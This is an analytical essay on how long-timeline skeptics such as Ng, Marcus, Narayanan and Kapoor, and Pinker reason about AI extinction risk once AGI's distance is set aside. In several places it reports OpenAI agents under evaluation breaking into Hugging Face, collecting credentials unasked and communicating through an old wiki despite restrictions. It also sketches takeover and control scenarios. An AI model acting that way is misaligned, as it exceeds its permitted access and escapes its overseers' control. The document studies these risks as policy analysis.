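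At the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi on 22 October, Ng said that people can't control airplanes perfectly but have learned to control them "pretty well" by repeatedly finding and fixing problems (NDTV Profit, 2026). "We are now in the middle of that process with AI," he said. He also described the Hugging Face break-in as a set of engineering problems and credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents more seriously afterwards.

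LeCun also compares AI to aviation, but he says engineers can't make a jet safe before anyone has invented it. In Ng's comparison the aircraft is already flying, so his argument doesn't require AGI to be far away. It is hard to reconcile with Ng's earlier view that nobody could work on the problem productively, unless making today's agents secure has nothing to do with controlling more capable ones.

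Distance still affects how reassuring the comparison is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AGI has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster in its first year, and that repairs halve the chance every year after that. By the fifth year the chance is below 1%, but the total over all years is about 19%, and most of that comes from the first two years. If engineers could complete five halvings on weaker systems before AGI arrived, the total would be about 0.6%. Ng may be right that repeated repairs will eventually make AI safe, but the risk until then depends on how many of those repairs come before AGI.

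His reading of the break-in is reasonable, since OpenAI's usual safeguards greatly reduced this behaviour, but they may not work on more capable systems.

Ng also rejects the idea that an AI has a will of its own, because a single company largely controls the agents. When someone dents a wall with a hammer, nobody blames the hammer, and he wants to "hold the humans that are driving the AI responsible". He warned that businesses would otherwise have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it". This is a good argument for liability, which gives companies a reason to be careful. But unlike a hammer, an agent can look for another way in when it is blocked, and the company that controlled the Hugging Face agents was not watching them at the time. Courts also can't punish anyone after an extinction, so the threat of punishment works best against smaller disasters.

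Ng does not say in any of these reports that AI is safe because AGI is far away. He may well regard its distance as an additional reason for calm, since news reports leave a lot out and he still thinks AGI has not arrived. But he has added enough other reasons that an early AGI alone would probably not alarm him. He has largely dropped the claim that safety work would be unproductive. In the 2023 conversation he preferred "doubling down on AI safety" to a pause. He also asked the Senate to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to study catastrophic scenarios and estimate how likely each was, partly to filter out the unrealistic ones.

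### Was it ever too early?

The Mars comparison relies on a problem that is slow and easy to see coming. A colony of 1,000 people that grew by 2% a year would take about 700 years to reach a billion, and at half a billion it would still have 35 years to prepare. Nobody can measure AI's progress the way a census measures population. Bengio writes that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, himself included, expected to wait decades for the abilities it turned out to have. Researchers have also overestimated progress, and Ng told LeCun that he had been too optimistic about self-driving cars and about robots that load dishwashers.

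In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell replied that when to act on a danger depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 50 years, nobody would wait until the year before to start work on deflecting it. He also thought overpopulation on Mars was a poor analogy, because nobody is trying to bring it about, whereas companies are spending heavily to build AGI. He compared their efforts to preparing to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

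Unlike the asteroid, AGI has no known arrival date, but this helps Ng's case less than it might seem to. Suppose the necessary research, laws and treaties would take 20 years. If AGI were certain to arrive between 2053 and 2073, people could safely start in 2033, and Ng would have been right to leave the problem alone in 2016. But if there were also a 20% chance of AGI before 2053, starting in 2033 would have a 20% chance of being too late. Waiting is safe only if you are confident that AGI will not come early, but Ng wrote in his Quora answer that nobody could predict when a breakthrough would happen.

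Bengio answers people who think AGI is many decades away with a similar argument. He agrees that AGI may need new breakthroughs and that progress could stall. But he says nobody can rule out that some trick added to current methods will be enough, and that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to put in place. His argument is more persuasive for institutions than for technical research, because a government can set up a regulator before anyone knows which design will succeed. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act, for example, already covers loss of control and models that copy themselves.

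Ng's argument is strongest for technical research, where early work may address the wrong kind of system. In the 2023 conversation, LeCun asked how anyone could design seatbelts for a car that didn't exist, and Ng agreed that it was hard to know how AGI would go until it was closer. Ng's Quora answer supports this, since he wrote that almost all of deep learning's economic value at the time came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. A researcher who spent those years making image classifiers safe would have had little to offer the engineers who had to contain OpenAI's agents.

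Suppose a year of safety research done long before AGI has a 10% chance of applying to the system that gets built, and a year of research done shortly before has an 80% chance. One late year is then worth eight early ones, so it makes sense to do most of the work late. But some work should still start early, because it takes time to train researchers and test ideas. Some early work also applies to many designs. Russell's robot that disables its off switch to fetch coffee could be built in many ways, and he was using that example years before OpenAI's agents began collecting credentials without being asked. Ng's personal choice not to join a committee was easy to defend in 2016, as long as someone else joined one.

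Waiting would also be safer if people could count on a clear warning. Ng described one for bioweapons in his Senate statement. He expects AI to let pharmaceutical companies produce numerous cures quickly and cheaply before it lets a poorly funded terrorist group create dangerous organisms, and governments could watch for those cures. He proposed no similar warning sign for an AI takeover.

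## Why does Gary Marcus expect catastrophes but not extinction?

Ng and LeCun expect engineers to fix AI's faults as they appear, but Marcus has much less confidence in the companies doing the fixing. He is a long-timeline skeptic who doubts that AGI is near and that AI will wipe out humanity, though he has warned for years that existing AI is dangerous. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (October 2026), he listed deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation and surveillance among generative AI's harms. He also agreed with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the latest wave of hacking was a "code red".

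He already held these views in 2023. That March he signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and argued in an essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, that a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious problems. He told CTech (2023) that AutoGPT, in which one bot has another write code without understanding security, was "a disaster waiting to happen". In May he asked the Senate for a national or international agency to govern AI, as Terra Daily reported.

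But Marcus did not sign the statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed later that month. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why people who really believed in existential risk were working on the technology. Briefly's version of the same interview with the news agency AFP, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, includes a scenario he did take seriously, and it doesn't require AGI. Someone uses AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war. He called such scenarios "pretty serious", then added, "Extinction? I don't know."

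Even then, his view depended partly on how far away AGI was. The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* reported that he thought existential threats may "currently" be overblown. A podcast description from the same spring, The Good Fight's *Will Humanity Survive AI?* (2023), says he thought the industry was on the wrong path to superintelligence, but that superintelligence might seriously threaten humanity when it eventually arrived. A serious threat need not mean extinction, but this is still a more worried view of the long run than LeCun or Ng expressed that year.

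### From under 1% to 3%

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk. According to the episode's description, they debated whether p(doom) is about 50% or less than 1%, and Marcus argued for the lower figure (Doom Debates, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, 2025). He later recalled that he had thought catastrophe was likely but outright doom was "vanishingly unlikely".

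Two months later Marcus raised his p(doom) to "maybe 3%". He explained in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* that he had changed his mind because of Elon Musk. When Musk's company xAI unveiled its latest chatbot, Grok 4, on 9 July, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen. Marcus took this as an admission that Musk did not know how to control his own AI and was prepared to go ahead anyway.

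Meanwhile, Grok was producing antisemitic and sexually violent text, and xAI tried for days to stop it without success. To Marcus, the company's account seemed to show that a few small changes had had large, unforeseen effects. He inferred that xAI aligned its models mainly by trial and error, and he thought it had skipped the usual pre-release checks or done them badly. While he was writing, the Washington Post reported that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok.

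Marcus listed what he thought it would take to "really screw up the planet". Most of the list describes a person with worldwide reach, influence over the news people see, devoted followers, leverage over governments, a taste for risk, and malice or at least reckless indifference to humanity. Only two items concern the AI, which must have a great deal of power and be under poor human control. He specified that it was "not necessarily very smart".

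He did not think AGI had come any closer. The same post calls Grok "a long way from AGI". That October, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he told the Royal Society in London that society was making a trillion-dollar bet on AGI being close, which he thought was a mistake. His risk estimate at least tripled while his timeline stayed roughly the same, so his timeline alone can't determine the estimate. A shorter timeline might still raise it, because more than one factor can affect it.

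Because Marcus's scenario can happen without AGI, his estimate needs a second term:

P(extinction) = P(extinction caused by AGI) + P(extinction caused by weaker AI)

In May the two terms together came to less than 1%. If the first had not changed by July, the second, the risk from bad actors, must have grown to more than 2%. More than two-thirds of Marcus's new figure would then come from a danger that could arise before AGI. Until July he had not expected that danger to end in extinction. He thought most plots, such as people making biological weapons at home, might do a lot of damage before somebody stopped them.

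The post makes a better case for catastrophe than for extinction. Marcus ends it by warning of an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", which humanity could survive. His scenario also relies heavily on a worldwide fleet of robots under Musk's control, but he puts the chance of Musk getting a billion robots at near zero this decade and not much higher next decade. Someone confident in both estimates would have trouble reaching 3% in the next twenty years by that path alone. Marcus may have had a longer period or military drones in mind, or he may simply have been frightened and picked a number to express that, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

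In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), Marcus argued that exaggerated claims about AGI had made the US government so eager for the technology that it had begun using unreliable systems in war. He thought this might accidentally accelerate wars and cause thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths. In this case, believing that AGI is near adds to the danger, because officials who believe it trust today's systems too much.

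### Eight billion people are hard to kill

Marcus says AI might kill some people, but he doubts it would kill everyone, mainly because humans are genetically diverse, live almost everywhere and are very resourceful. This reason doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

Each trait protects against a different kind of attack. Genetic diversity makes it likely that some people will resist any given disease. Geography protects people the disease never reaches, and resourceful people can change their behaviour once they see what is happening. Suppose a pathogen reaches all but 1 in 1,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people and kills 99% of those it reaches. About 91 million survive, of whom 8.3 million never caught it. If an equally deadly second pathogen then spreads through the same connected population, about 9 million people survive. A third leaves about 8.3 million. Further pathogens make almost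 no difference, because nearly everyone still alive is somewhere that pathogens don't reach.

This would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it still wouldn't be extinction. To kill everyone, an attacker would also need a quite different way to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and at polar stations. A terrorist group or a careless company would be very unlikely to have one, so the argument is strong when applied to accidents and most human attackers. It also explains why Musk in particular alarmed Marcus. Robots everywhere, satellites and troops on the ground could reach people whom distance would otherwise protect.

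The argument is weaker against a superintelligent system that took and kept control of the world's industry. Diversity and resourcefulness help people recover from a catastrophe, but they don't help much if the harm never ends. The 8.3 million survivors in the example are safe because nobody is looking for them. Such a system could search for them indefinitely, or it could ignore them and make the planet uninhabitable. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects the planet to become uninhabitable. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News in September 2026, he said that AIs that didn't care about people but wanted to run more computers would by default make the world unlivable for humans.

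Resilience also doesn't protect survivors from living under machines they could never remove from power. Marcus gave his 3% figure when discussing whether humans would "literally go extinct", so it isn't comparable to an estimate that also includes disempowerment.

In May 2025, Marcus judged that a catastrophe was likely but put the chance of extinction below 1%. The gap may show how much resilience lowers his estimate of extinction risk. If "likely" means at least a 50% chance, then fewer than 1 in 50 of the catastrophes he expects would end in extinction. By July the ratio was up to 3 in 50. On this reading, he already expected AI to cause a disaster, so his relative calm about extinction did not come from thinking AGI was far away.

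But very different beliefs can produce the same totals. Suppose someone gives catastrophes from misuse a 50% chance and thinks 1 in 500 of them would kill everyone, which adds 0.1% to the chance of extinction. They give an AGI takeover only a 2% chance, mainly because they think AGI is far off, but they think 40% of takeovers would end in extinction, which adds 0.8%. The total is 0.9%, below 1% as before, but this time it is low mainly because they think AGI is far off. To tell which person Marcus resembles, we need to know what he thinks would happen if a superintelligent machine did try to take over.

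Marcus addressed this in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that machines were not yet superintelligent, though they presumably would be eventually. Even if they were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, he said, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the annihilation of the whole species. He had never seen people who predict extinction do so with any sophistication. He added that they seemed to know nothing about how war works, although they were imagining a war between humans and machines.

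Marcus came close to testing directly whether his skepticism depends on AGI being far away. He supposed that AGI was near, would not obey us and could not be switched off, and he still was not persuaded that it would cause extinction. He did not give a probability, though, and saying that nobody has shown how extinction would happen is a weaker claim than saying it is unlikely. He also has a reason to play the danger down. He believes that warnings of doom have drawn investment to the leading AI companies and concentrated power in them, which he considers highly dangerous in itself.

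### Can anyone say how AI would do it?

Marcus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have made the best attempt to explain how AI could cause human extinction. Max Tegmark, the physicist who helped organise the 2023 pause letter, called their book the most important of the decade, while the New York Times compared it to Scientology. Marcus, who reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement, wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* that the truth was "somewhere in between" and advised readers neither to panic nor to dismiss it. A year later he still praised the book as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he found its explanation of how extinction might happen unconvincing.

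The usual suggestion for how AI could cause extinction is a synthetic plague. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that it is hard to get from a design for a virus to an actual virus. He said the sequence, temperature, order of assembly and environment all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the result. He compared the process to building with Lego without the instructions, and said drug design would be very easy if such designs usually worked.

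Suppose that making and spreading the pathogen takes 20 steps, and that each has a 90% chance of going right. The whole sequence works only 12% of the time, but after 20 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is over 92%. The risk then depends on whether anyone stops the attempts. Xing argues that chemical weapons are still rare, even though designs for them are openly available on the internet, because laws and police control the supplies. If each failed attempt in the example has a 20% chance of being discovered, and discovery ends the project, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 41%.

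Both numbers depend on how capable the AI is. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the first attempt works 82% of the time, and the authorities may have no failures to discover. So Xing's point about laboratory work depends partly on AI's present abilities and would weaken as AI improved. His point about supplies would hold for longer, since even a brilliant design needs equipment and materials.

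Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed a way round the supply controls. Many scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. A much smarter system with harmful goals could trick one of them into building and releasing a virus. The scientist would have a licence and a plausible reason for every order. Soares suggested that the AI might not need to trick anyone, because it could use an automated biological laboratory. Larsen's route seems more plausible for the near future, and it supports a forecast of catastrophe well enough. But neither man explained to CNN how the virus would reach the last few million people.

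Robots could reach them, and Marcus and Soares have unexpectedly similar concerns about robots. Soares fears machines that can build power plants and more factories for machines, until humans can no longer turn them off. Marcus's worst case includes the robots Musk plans to build. The two disagree about when such robots might exist, and CNN noted that Musk has repeatedly missed his own target dates for Optimus, his company's humanoid robot.

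On nuclear weapons, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to travel on a USB drive, so its attackers needed physical access, and they got it. Marcus worries about a simpler failure, in which governments remove this barrier themselves by putting language models in the chain of command. In the scenario he described in 2023, AI only has to mislead the people who control the weapons and needs no access to the weapons themselves.

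Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible means of extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that they could not rule out extinction. But all three would require human action, and anyone trying to cause extinction would have to "overcome significant constraints". Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each relies on critical assumptions that nobody can test.

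Soares does not accept that he needs to name the weapon. He told CNN that he worries about an AI that starts with almost nothing and ends up with its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, rather than one that takes ours. He argues that an AI that improved itself without human help would find methods people can't imagine. A familiar version of this argument uses chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. But the grandmaster starts with as many pieces as the beginner, and a legal move always takes effect. If the grandmaster started with few enough pieces, the beginner would win. A new AI would start with no factories and no army, and its plans could fail for the reasons Xing gives.

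Xing calls the appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving", acceptable in a debate but not as a basis for legislation. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* traces the problem to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which merges understanding the world with acting in it. If anything intelligent enough can by definition steer the world, they have assumed their conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it doesn't show that understanding would fail to bring power. People with little physical strength have acquired a great deal of power by understanding things and persuading others.

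Shapira's argument doesn't depend on a particular weapon either. In June 2026 he summarised it in three claims: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, people won't align the first such systems, and even with aligned ones "the equilibrium is lethal" (Shapira, 2026). The last claim is the most awkward for Marcus, who asks how a machine's motive would lead to everyone's death. If Shapira is right, people would die in a stable world containing superintelligence even though the machines had no motive to kill them. But he would then have to explain why no humans at all could survive in that world, which is much the same explanation Marcus has been asking for.

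Neither side can test its central belief in advance, because nobody has seen a superintelligent machine or how well human resilience holds up against one. Demanding a detailed mechanism is reasonable when someone claims that extinction is nearly certain, since a claim that strong needs strong support. The demand is much less effective against someone who puts the risk at 5%, because that risk can consist largely of things nobody has thought of.

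### How much of the low figure depends on distance?

Marcus does repeatedly cite how far off the danger is. In July 2025 he wrote that part of his reasoning in May had been that AI malice was unlikely, "at least any time soon", and in September 2026 he used almost the same words about takeover attempts. He also said in the 2025 post that Grok was hardly smart enough to plan world domination and that "we still have time to think about all this, and to prepare". The full headline of the later post states only that AI will not kill everyone *by 2030*. In a companion post quoted by Talking Points Memo, he said he disagreed with Coxon "around timing", though he found Coxon's picture of the laboratories disconcerting and plausible.

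These remarks affect different parts of a risk estimate. Grok's distance from AGI lowers the probability that AGI will arrive soon. Time to prepare lowers the risk if AGI does arrive, because people may first find better alignment methods or take language models out of weapons. Grok's limits also reduce the risk from a reckless owner, who could do more damage with a more capable system. So even the danger that doesn't require AGI would grow if AGI came early.

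The July post gives no probability that AGI will arrive, but we can bound how much that probability matters. The table compares Marcus's May 2025 estimate of under 1%, made before he factored in Musk, with Shapira's 50%. It assumes that Shapira gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by whatever end date they share. For three probabilities of arrival that Marcus might hold, it shows how much of the gap between their estimates this difference would explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

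| Marcus's chance of AGI by the end date | Highest possible conditional risk | Share of the gap with Shapira due to timelines |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | At most 56% |
| 30% | 3.3% | At most 28% |
| 90% | 1.1% | None |

One of the first two rows probably fits Marcus best, because he wrote that he was betting on humanity "for the foreseeable future", which sounds more like a few decades than all of the future. The last row would apply if he meant his figure to cover all of the future, since he presumably expects superintelligence eventually. Timelines explain up to half of the gap in the first row and up to a quarter in the second, and the rest comes from how dangerous he thinks AGI would be. If "vanishingly unlikely" meant 0.1% rather than almost 1%, the share in the first row would fall to 35%.

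The table leaves out the value of time to prepare. If AGI arrived next year, before anyone had prepared, the conditional risk might be three times as high as if it arrived in 2045, which in the middle row would mean up to 10% instead of 3.3%. Resilience would still keep the figure far below Shapira's, but Marcus would not be calm about it, since he became "really frightened" at 3%. LeCun's and Ng's estimates could multiply several times and they could still describe the danger as science fiction, whereas an early AGI could easily raise Marcus's estimate to a level he already finds alarming.

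## What do other long-timeline skeptics say once distance is set aside?

People who think AI is unlikely to cause extinction often hold one of three beliefs: that AGI will come late, that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, or that superintelligence is possible but people could control it. If AGI arrived next year, it would refute only the first. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan doesn't rely on AGI being far away. According to Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan has at times argued that something like AGI may already be here, yet he thinks extinction by AI is about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow and wiping us out.

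Rodney Brooks, Melanie Mitchell, Steven Pinker and the co-authors Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mix these beliefs in different proportions.

### Brooks's dates

Brooks is a roboticist who spent decades at MIT and co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He predicted that an AI system with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse would arrive "no earlier than" 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048. He does not expect that before 2050 any robot will understand people as well as a six-year-old does.

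Brooks (2026) judged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions had held up well and had, if anything, been too optimistic. He had thought a laboratory robot might carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door in 2025, but nobody had demonstrated one. He had also predicted that AI's "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research already published when he wrote. LLMs fitted that description in 2023, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. Brooks (2026) explained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that by the summer he was confident enough to mark several predictions for 2027 and 2028 as correct in advance.

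This record is less impressive than it sounds, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2029 or never. It shows that machines have seldom arrived before Brooks's earliest dates. But several of his AI predictions are about physical skills, such as getting around a cluttered home or helping an elderly person out of bed. AGI only has to match people at intellectual tasks, so it could arrive while robots still struggled with such physical tasks.

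None of the dated predictions is about extinction. Brooks came closer to the subject in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, where he criticised "Hollywood scenarios" in which superintelligence appears in an otherwise unchanged world. He expected people to live with many lesser machines first, and to change both the machines and their surroundings along the way. This argument would still apply to an early AGI if it came gradually. He also criticised arguments that appeal to a future technology so advanced that its limits are unknown, because nobody can refute them. That objection is about evidence, so it would no longer apply once people could measure an AGI's limits.

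If AGI came soon, Brooks's forecasts would be only partly reassuring. He expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" beside human ones beyond 2036, so an early AGI would depend on people for much physical work. Systems that look autonomous often depend on people already. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked junctions because they were waiting for a human to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But Brooks also thinks that LLMs are unfit for release straight from training and will need mechanisms to keep them "boxed in", and nobody has yet invented these for most applications. He gives the industry until 2036 to work on them, so an AGI built from an LLM in 2028 would arrive before much of that work was done.

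### Would a superintelligent machine misunderstand us?

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also thinks people underestimate how far AI has to go. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) she identified four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which she compares to calling the first monkey that climbed a tree progress towards landing on the Moon. They assume that what is easy for humans is easy for machines. They describe programs with words like "understand", which overstate what the programs do. And they assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer could have it without a body.

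Skeptics don't agree on all of this. The idea that tasks easy for humans are hard for AI is known as Moravec's paradox, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists a January 2026 essay in which Narayanan calls it "neither true nor useful". In any case, all four points are about how hard AGI is to build, and none would be a reason for calm once it was built.

Mitchell made another argument at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, where she and LeCun opposed Bengio and Tegmark on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Worried researchers sometimes imagine a machine told to fix climate change that does so by getting rid of people. Mitchell thinks such a machine is a contradiction, because if it were smarter than humans in every respect, it would understand why they gave it the goal and that they didn't want to die.

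This reason would still hold once AGI arrives, and might even grow stronger, since a machine with common sense should make fewer literal-minded mistakes. The usual reply is that a machine can understand what people want and do something else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined in anyway. Mitchell partly answers this in her 2021 paper, where she doubts that intelligence can be separated from the emotions and culture that shape a person's goals. If she is right, engineers could not give a highly intelligent system an arbitrary goal. But the evidence comes from humans, who acquired their intelligence and goals together. Pinker is calm because he thinks the opposite, that intelligence and goals are separate.

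### How slow diffusion could make AI safer

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not call themselves skeptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They give no date for AGI, which they do not consider an important milestone. They expect diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, to be slow.

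They distinguish between new AI methods, the products built on them, and people's use of those products, each of which takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

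They argue from this that an AI system will have to work reliably on less important decisions before any organisation gives it power over important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then switch it off and redesign it. It would never get to run a factory, let alone take over the world's resources to make more paperclips.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require AGI to be far away. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. They think AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly. Narayanan said in a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that the effects would take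 "decades, not months or years", though he counted existential threats among the valid worries.

However, slow diffusion also puts the risk far in the future, with the delay counted from AGI's arrival instead of from now. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, organisations hand over another 2% of important decisions to it each year, and a takeover is possible only once they have handed over half. No takeover could happen before 2055. If the chance of one after that is about 1% a year, the probability by 2100 is 36%. Asking these forecasters about AGI in five years would not alarm them, but asking how dangerous AI would be once it was making most of the important decisions might. The skeptics in the Rosenberg study expected a similar delay between powerful AI and the displacement of humans, and slow diffusion is one reason someone might expect it.

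The delay postpones the danger, and also reduces it if people use the time to improve their controls. If better controls cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the probability by 2100 falls to about 4%.

Critics dispute the delay itself. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Average adoption speed is also a poor guide to risk, because a hospital that waits twenty years to adopt AI does not slow a company that gives its agents wide powers immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that one very large and careless company might "take down civilization with it", and they regard such concentrations of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents. Their essay leaves out military AI, which includes the use of AI that worries Marcus most.

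The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They had written that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, but these agents were still in OpenAI's own tests. Organisations' caution about adopting untried technology offers no protection against a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They noted that other OpenAI agents under evaluation had attacked a software repository and used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and they offered their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

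### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor also have an argument that doesn't depend on AGI being far away. They divide the feared path to disaster into two steps. A more capable AI gains more power, and then the powerful AI escapes human control. Many safety researchers assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, making sure that a powerful AI wants what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power.

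Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. "Least privilege" gives each system access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system that crosses a preset limit, and stock exchanges have used them on automated trading since the crash of 2010. Designers can also make actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. None of these methods requires the AI to have good intentions. The 2025 guide says that controlling AI without aligning it is not "particularly hard".

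The Hugging Face agents reached the internet through a shared software service, so applying least privilege more strictly might have stopped them. That suggests the methods are sound, but that a leading AI company can fail to apply them properly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that control is easy depends on their claim that AI will not become much more capable than people assisted by AI. They concede that machines far outplay humans at chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing, but they think few real tasks are like that. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters here because human oversight is a weak control if an AI can talk its overseers into releasing it. They discount experiments in which an AI persuaded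 people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity willingly.

An AI that could reliably talk engineers into handing over their passwords would refute these predictions, but the early arrival of AGI would not by itself. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same. They doubt it would lead to superintelligence, because most of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in things like laws and the time that experiments take. Still, their footnote implies that they should worry more if AGI came early by that route.

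We can't say how much more, because they decline to give a probability. In 2024 they published an essay arguing that estimates of existential risk were too unreliable to guide policy. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, though it was already either on course or not. But the 2% was useful while nobody knew which. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the worrying assumptions are true, and a 20% chance of extinction if they are, also arrives at 2%. A speculative risk can still be large, and *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to the 2025 essay, objects to putting risks in a speculative category and then giving them low priority.

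### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They point out that humans use tools, including AI, and so see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with it. They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans have gained that power through technology, with hardly any change in their biology.

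Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, reached a similar view by studying minds. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate on AI, and Pinker replied with an open letter instead. He first argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can know only as much about the world as observation and experiment reveal.

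In October Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point pass humans. His argument depends only on this. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proved" that machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. Words like "big" are vague in close cases, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

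Alexander also cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI systems' benchmark scores. This is good evidence that AI abilities tend to rise together, but weaker evidence about abilities that no benchmark measures, such as running a government or winning a war.

If the pattern holds more widely, AI systems' uneven abilities will protect people only for a while. Suppose one general factor accounts for 80% of the variation in each of 20 abilities, the rest is random, and human level on each is two standard deviations above the average AI system. A system three standard deviations above average on the general factor would still be worse than humans at about one of the 20. A system four standard deviations above average would almost certainly be better at all of them. In that case, Pinker's point that every system has weaknesses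 is a reason to expect superintelligence later, but not to rule it out.

His point about experiments holds up better. Suppose an invention takes ten rounds of work, each with a month of thinking and a month of testing. A machine that thought instantly would still need ten months instead of twenty, however intelligent it was. It could finish sooner by choosing its experiments well or running several at once, and some dangerous activities, such as breaking into computers, need few slow experiments. But this limit applies to AGI whenever it arrives. Hanania and Pinker discussed a related idea, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, in an email exchange in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

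Pinker's other well-known argument, from *Enlightenment Now* (2018), is that a clever machine need not want power. LeCun and Zador made the same argument a year later, and Pinker's version has the same weakness as theirs.

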